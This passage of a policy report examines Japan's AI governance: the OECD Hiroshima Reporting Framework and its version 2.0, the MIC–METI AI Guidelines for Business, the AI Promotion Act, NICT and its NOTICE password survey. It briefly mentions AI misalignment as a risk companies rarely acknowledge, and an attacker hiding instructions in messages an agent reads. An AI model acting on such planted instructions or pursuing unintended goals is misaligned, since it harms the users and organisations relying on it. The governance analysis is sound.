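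Flexibility also brings in more participants, since a telephone company, a school and a frontier developer could hardly answer the same strict form. Several interviewees liked the vague definition of advanced AI because it let them cover newer systems such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using other software. But many interviewees complained that they could not tell what some questions meant or how much detail to give.

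Comparable reports would help users such as a hospital that is choosing between two AI suppliers and needs to see which one tests more thoroughly. They would also help careful companies, which get little credit for good practice if outsiders cannot tell it from a well-written report. However, Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparisons that would expose their gaps.

### Ranking and checking

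This resistance surfaced in June 2025, when Ema and colleagues presented a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of reports at a University of Tokyo meeting attended by officials from MIC and the Cabinet Office. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD met the same reaction and explains that a ranking could penalise honesty, because a company that admits to a weakness would score lower than one that leaves it out.

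Ema and colleagues largely accepted this. They cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target, and recommended treating reports as "credit for transparency efforts". They suggested that audits could take place under a separate arrangement.

They were right to object to rankings, because scores for these reports would mostly measure how well they were written, and companies would soon learn to write for the score. But the objection doesn't apply to verification. An auditor who confirmed that a company had run the red-team exercise it described would not be ranking anyone, and would make honest reports more valuable. Many of the people at the meeting also worked for the companies in question, which matters when weighing their objection.

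Bogen and colleagues proposed that companies state which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who did the work, when, and what they found. This is milder than compulsory audits because a company with no audit could still file. MIC abandoned its voluntary certification scheme in 2017 because companies feared that it would become compulsory. Similar fears could defeat this proposal, although it would require much less of companies.

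Fewer than half of the seventeen organisations that helped design the questionnaire had reported by late November 2025. Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks were among those that had not. These companies almost certainly understood what the framework was for, so they probably saw too little benefit in reporting, or too much risk. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments in the Friends Group could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or fund projects, which would give companies a commercial reason to write one.

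### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version was meant mainly to bring in smaller firms, and it addresses several complaints about version 1.

| Complaint about version 1 | What the OECD did in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Companies did not know whether to answer as developers or users of AI | It tailored questions to model developers, application developers and deployers |
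| Open questions produced uneven answers | It combined tick-boxes with free text in several questions |
| The form took small firms too long | It made the form simpler and more structured |
| New technology had overtaken the questions | It added questions about AI agents |
| Nobody checked the answers | It kept the rule that its staff do not verify them |

Tick-boxes make it possible to count organisations' answers and find gaps that would be hard to see in essays. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations built or deployed AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, as well as the model. This is a gap because an agent with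 access to a company's payments can do damage that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

The new version also overlaps with European law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison in which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, matched 80 percent of the questions to requirements under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The alignment was strong or partial for 58 percent of the matched questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company can therefore reuse some of its EU paperwork for the OECD. It cannot use an OECD report to show that it complies with EU law, so the doubt about interoperability remains.

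Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most serious criticism of version 2.0 in *Unmitigated?*. They welcome the structured questions, including those on systemic risks, but point out that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they are exposed to or which measures address which risks. A company could describe its risk committee, testing and incident procedures without naming one risk that its own products create, so readers could not judge whether the measures were the right ones.

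Saeri and colleagues found some evidence that companies will not fill this gap unprompted. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they found. Of the companies developing general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed, so the figures do not cover all frontier developers. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measures against AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk.

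Climate reporting offers a more hopeful precedent. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But that reporting had two advantages the Reporting Framework lacks, since it was compulsory and emissions have a common unit.

### Who has reported since

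By 29 May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026). Anthropic was not among them but filed a report. Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google also filed reports, as all three had in 2025.

By 30 November, the OECD had listed 35 reports from 2026, including 31 that it published together on 2 October. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged in May were on the list. Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had pledged but not yet filed. The OECD accepts reports at any time.

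Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which had produced none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. In the first year, Japan had produced the most reports, nine of 25. Companies seem to report when their own government is promoting the process, so the American presidency in 2027 will test whether they do so without much encouragement.

The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next full analysis. It has since extended the deadline to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026). That article and the one on agents give early findings, but the full analysis has not appeared.

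Annual reporting is the only requirement that anyone can check from the list alone. At least eight of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026, more than 12 months after their first reports.

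## The ministry's work in Japan: business guidelines and the research institute NICT

The Reporting Framework has reached few Japanese organisations. The AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC writes with METI, the industry ministry, are meant for a much larger group. These voluntary guidelines are for anyone who develops, provides or uses AI at work, including public bodies, from a company that trains a large language model to a town hall with a chatbot.

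### How three guidelines became one

Before 2024, a Japanese company looking for official advice on AI had to consult MIC's 2017 draft guidelines for developers, its 2019 guidelines on use and METI's guidelines on governance. The two ministries merged these documents and published the result on 19 April 2024. MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society and a METI study group prepared the text, with comments from about 100 experts.

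MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) shows what the business guidelines took from each earlier document. The basic values of dignity, diversity and sustainability come from the Cabinet Office's Social Principles. MIC's guidelines contributed to the common principles and the duties for each role. METI supplied the method for managing AI inside an organisation, which is to analyse the risks, set goals, design a management system, run it, evaluate it and start again when circumstances change.

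Organisations are to apply seven of the ten common principles in their own work: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, which they pursue together with the rest of society, are education, fair competition and innovation. Controllability, a separate principle in 2017, is now one item under safety.

| Role | What the organisation does | Example of what the ministries ask |
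|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Trains or adjusts AI models | Keep records of the data and methods |
| AI provider | Builds AI into a product or service | Tell customers about risks, faults and updates |
| AI business user | Uses AI in its own work | Follow the provider's instructions and check the output |

People who use AI privately have no duties under the guidelines, and neither do suppliers of data.

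The main text of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) is about 40 pages long and explains the reasons for the principles and what organisations should do. The appendix explains how to do it and runs to more than 190 pages, with checklists and worksheets published separately. The ministries present the appendix as a set of examples from which each organisation chooses according to its risks and resources.

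### A company with two roles

The Japanese appendix, MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), includes the example of Company Z, which sells an AI agent for sales and customer support. One department fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Another designs the agent's workflow, connects it to customer databases and sells the service to Company Y. Z is therefore both a developer and a provider, and Y is a business user.

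As a developer, Z should check before fine-tuning that the original model's licence allows commercial use and that the model comes from a trustworthy source. It should handle any personal information in its training data lawfully and check the data and the finished model for bias. The appendix also suggests setting an accuracy standard in advance and retraining the model if it falls below it. As far as possible, Z should document its data, labelling and algorithms well enough for an outsider to verify them, but it does not have to disclose all of these documents.

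As a provider, Z should stay within the uses that the original model's developer intended and examine how Y's working conditions differ from those the developer expected. After the launch, Z should keep checking for bias and misuse, and tell Y about foreseeable risks, failures and updates. It also needs terms of service and a privacy policy. If Y uses the agent's output to evaluate individuals, Y should tell them so and have a person make the final judgement.

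Many of the duties require one organisation to explain its system to the next. A provider that buys a model from another company has a commercial reason to press for answers. Z's double role weakens that incentive, because the explanation passes between two of its own departments, which both want the product to sell. Y can still ask to see Z's records, and can make access to them a contractual right, but it has to think of doing so.

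### The Hiroshima duties, and a change of wording

The ministries added the Hiroshima documents to these general duties. Businesses should follow the Guiding Principles for all AI actors where relevant. The ministries also refer developers of advanced AI systems to the Code of Conduct and expect those that follow it to take part in the Reporting Framework. Z's model might count as advanced because it is generative, but Z decides whether it does.

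In 2026 the ministries softened what they ask of these developers. The tracked changes in MIC's appendix show that developers of advanced systems previously "should comply" with the Code. In version 1.2 it is "desirable" for them to refer to it, and in the main text they are "encouraged to refer to" it. Neither wording carries a penalty, but the old one let critics argue that a company had fallen short of what its own government asked. A company can meet the new request by reading the Code. The change is odd because MIC promotes the Code abroad.

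### Agents and robots in version 1.2

MIC and METI call the guidelines a "living document" and have revised them about once a year. They released a first update in November 2024, version 1.1 (*AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）*, 2025) on 28 March 2025, and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) still described version 1.2 as the latest in its summer newsletter.

The main additions are AI agents and physical AI. Version 1.1 did not define an AI agent, and many of the experts whom the ministries consulted in October 2025 complained about this. Five months later, MIC and METI defined an agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". Physical AI, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, takes in information through sensors, works out how to achieve a goal that people have set, and acts "without human intervention". Read literally,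 that excludes a robot that waits for approval before it moves, but this matters little because the general duties apply to any AI system.

At a meeting of the ministry's AI governance study group on 2 December 2025, MIC officials treated AI agents as free to choose how to reach their goals, but not the goals themselves, according to the minutes (MIC, *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要*, 2025). They wanted people to make the important decisions, such as those affecting someone's life or property. They also warned that too many requests for approval would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

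One member, Hayashi, raised the concern that if an agent narrows down the options and supplies the reasons, the person who approves its proposal may be deciding very little. Another member, Kozuka, pointed out that human approval means different things for different companies, since a provider has to design its service and contracts so that the customer can approve an action.

According to Oh-Ebashi, the ministries advise organisations in the final appendix to build in human judgement and to apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Company Z's agent might need to read a customer's file and send an email, but not to delete the file or export the whole database. Least privilege is probably the more dependable safeguard, because it still works when the person approving the agent's actions is tired or in a hurry, and it limits the damage if an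 attacker hides instructions in a message that the agent reads. In a footnote, the ministries concede that human monitoring alone may not keep up with fast exchanges between AI systems, and suggest studying ways for AI systems to monitor one another. MIC's advisers had put the same idea on their research list in 2017.

The ministries also tried to make it easier to apply the "risk-based approach", under which an organisation takes more precautions where the possible harm is greater or more likely. Companies had told the ministries they lacked the staff or methods to judge the likelihood and severity of harm. The appendix now refers companies to a Japanese industry report and to the European Union's list of high-risk AI uses, so they can use the EU's categories without the legal duties attached to them.

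### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed a law on AI, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, in May 2025, and it took full effect in September. Most of the duties in it fall on the government, which must draw up a national AI plan and support research, skills and computing facilities. Businesses must cooperate with government measures but face no fine for refusing. The government can also investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give the businesses involved guidance and advice.

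The prime minister heads the AI Strategic Headquarters created by the Act, and every cabinet minister is a member. MIC, an early organiser in the field, is therefore now one ministry among many. On 19 December 2025 the headquarters issued its own guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, as Article 13 of the Act requires. These are also voluntary and meant for everyone involved with AI, so they overlap with the AI Guidelines for Business.

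At the December meeting, MIC officials proposed dividing the work among ministries. The business guidelines would cover risks common to all industries and refer readers elsewhere for rules on finance, medicine and other fields, which the responsible ministries know best. MIC keeps the joint guidelines, its telecommunications powers, the Hiroshima AI Process and its research institute. It also issues technical advice, including its March 2026 guidelines on securing AI systems.

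MIC supports the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 to study how to evaluate AI systems. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a body under METI, and several ministries cooperate in its work. It has published a guide to safety evaluation and an evaluation tool, and has compared the business guidelines with the US government's framework for managing AI risk. It also sends an observer to MIC's study group. Companies do not need a licence or approval from the institute to release an AI model.

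### Do companies follow the guidelines?

The best available figures come from an October 2025 survey by MIC and METI, in which 81 percent of respondents knew the guidelines and 46 percent used them. The most common use, reported by 41 respondents, was to write or update internal rules. Thirty had shared the guidelines inside their organisation as a reference, and ten had used them for contracts, quality control or similar arrangements with outside parties or other departments.

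These figures probably overstate how widely companies use the guidelines. The ministries surveyed members of five industry associations, among them the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association, whose members have more reason than most to keep up with AI policy. "Using" the guidelines could also mean only circulating them, and the survey would not reveal whether a company had ever tested its system for bias. So there is decent evidence that the guidelines influence internal rules at some interested companies, but none on how many companies follow them in practice.

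MIC and METI give two main reasons for preferring soft law: AI changes faster than parliament can legislate, and detailed obligations might discourage innovation in a country that hopes AI will relieve its labour shortage. The first reason has some support. The ministries went from complaints about agents to published advice in five months. The EU, by contrast, has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Soft law also has diplomatic appeal. Teramura, an MIC negotiator, told the study group that officials from Southeast Asia often agreed when he explained that Japan wanted to avoid regulation where possible.

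Speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but not every duty in the guidelines is technical. MIC and METI also ask each organisation to name a person responsible for accountability and to tell people when it uses AI to help evaluate them. Neither request is likely to be out of date in five years. Parliament could make both compulsory without slowing research, and a person turned down for a job would then have a right to know if AI was involved.

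Existing laws on privacy, copyright and discrimination still apply to AI, even if a company ignores the guidelines. Contracts can also help enforce the guidelines. If Y's contract requires Z to follow them, Y may be able to sue when Z does not. But this protects customers with bargaining power better than it protects the people the system is used to judge.

Some of those consulted complained that companies gain nothing from following the guidelines, and many more complained that the documents are too long and abstract. The ministries have since produced a draft handbook for beginners and a chatbot that answers questions in several languages, which should help organisations that want to comply but do not know where to start. To give other organisations a reason to comply, the ministries' December paper suggested a prize for good practice.

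### How MIC oversees NICT

MIC has much more direct influence over the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute. The minister appoints its president and sets its objectives for several years at a time. NICT writes a plan to meet them, which the minister must approve, and a more detailed plan for each year. Every year the minister grades the results after hearing from outside experts. Much of NICT's money comes from a grant in the ministry's budget, although it also wins research contracts. Its researchers choose their own methods within these limits.

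This arrangement has given Japan some AI of its own. In July 2023 NICT announced a prototype language model with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on 350 gigabytes of Japanese web text. The model was never a serious rival to the leading American ones. The text has probably been more useful than the model, because good Japanese training data is scarce and NICT had been collecting web pages for years. NICT has since worked on Japanese models with companies including KDDI and Preferred Networks. It is also developing a platform for testing the reliability and safety of large language models, and MIC and METI cite the platform in the business guidelines.

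Machine translation is the older and more visible success. NICT offers a free speech-translation app, VoiceTra, and companies license the technology behind it. Ambulance crews use a version with ready-made phrases to question patients who do not speak Japanese. To improve the system, NICT and MIC ask companies and public bodies to donate translations they have already paid for.

NICT also supports MIC's diplomacy. Japan hosted the summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in November 2022 and then chaired it for a year, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). In July 2024, GPAI partnered with the OECD, and NICT opened the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center. The center's staff work with the OECD and with similar centres in France and Canada. They run research on AI agents, workshops for experts and a student network, and they support projects connected with the Hiroshima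 AI Process.

### The NOTICE survey

Setting objectives and grading results works well enough for a translation app, but it was harder to apply to NOTICE, a survey that NICT began in February 2019 with MIC and internet providers. NICT searches Japan's internet addresses for routers, cameras and other connected devices. If a device requires a password, NICT's computers try a list of common ones. If one works, NICT informs the internet provider, which identifies the customer and asks them to change the password.

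Japanese law normally forbids logging in to another person's device without permission. MIC could not waive that rule by approving a research plan, so parliament amended the law governing NICT in 2018 to allow the tests for five years. Parliament later allowed the tests to continue and widened the programme to cover other security weaknesses.

Critics objected that a state institute was accessing people's devices without asking, including cameras inside homes. They also feared that a list of badly protected devices would help criminals if it leaked. The government replied that NICT would only check whether a password worked and would not look at images or read communications. NICT also had to follow strict rules on storing the results, under a plan that the minister approved. Doing nothing also had risks, because criminals were already trying the same passwords to take over devices and use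 them in attacks.

That reply deals with what NICT does after it gets in, but not with the lack of consent. The supervision was also not very independent, since the ministry that approved the safeguards was promoting the survey. A good annual grade can show that NICT carried out its plan competently, but whether the state should have been trying passwords on private cameras at all was a question for parliament.

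Only a small share of the devices the survey reached accepted a weak password, but this still led to thousands of warnings over the years. Neither NICT nor the providers could make owners act on the warnings.

### Disinformation and local government

MIC also works on false information online. Its expert group published a final report in September 2024, and the ministry pays for the development and testing of technical countermeasures. It has backed Originator Profile, a technology that attaches verifiable information about the publisher to web articles and advertisements. This can help readers spot a fake newspaper page, but it does not show whether a genuine newspaper's reporting is accurate. In December 2025, MIC revised its handbook for local governments on introducing AI, with advice on confidential information, staff training and who should be in charge. Small towns may struggle to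 follow this advice. Respondents to the October survey warned that local governments have few people who know enough about AI to assess its risks.
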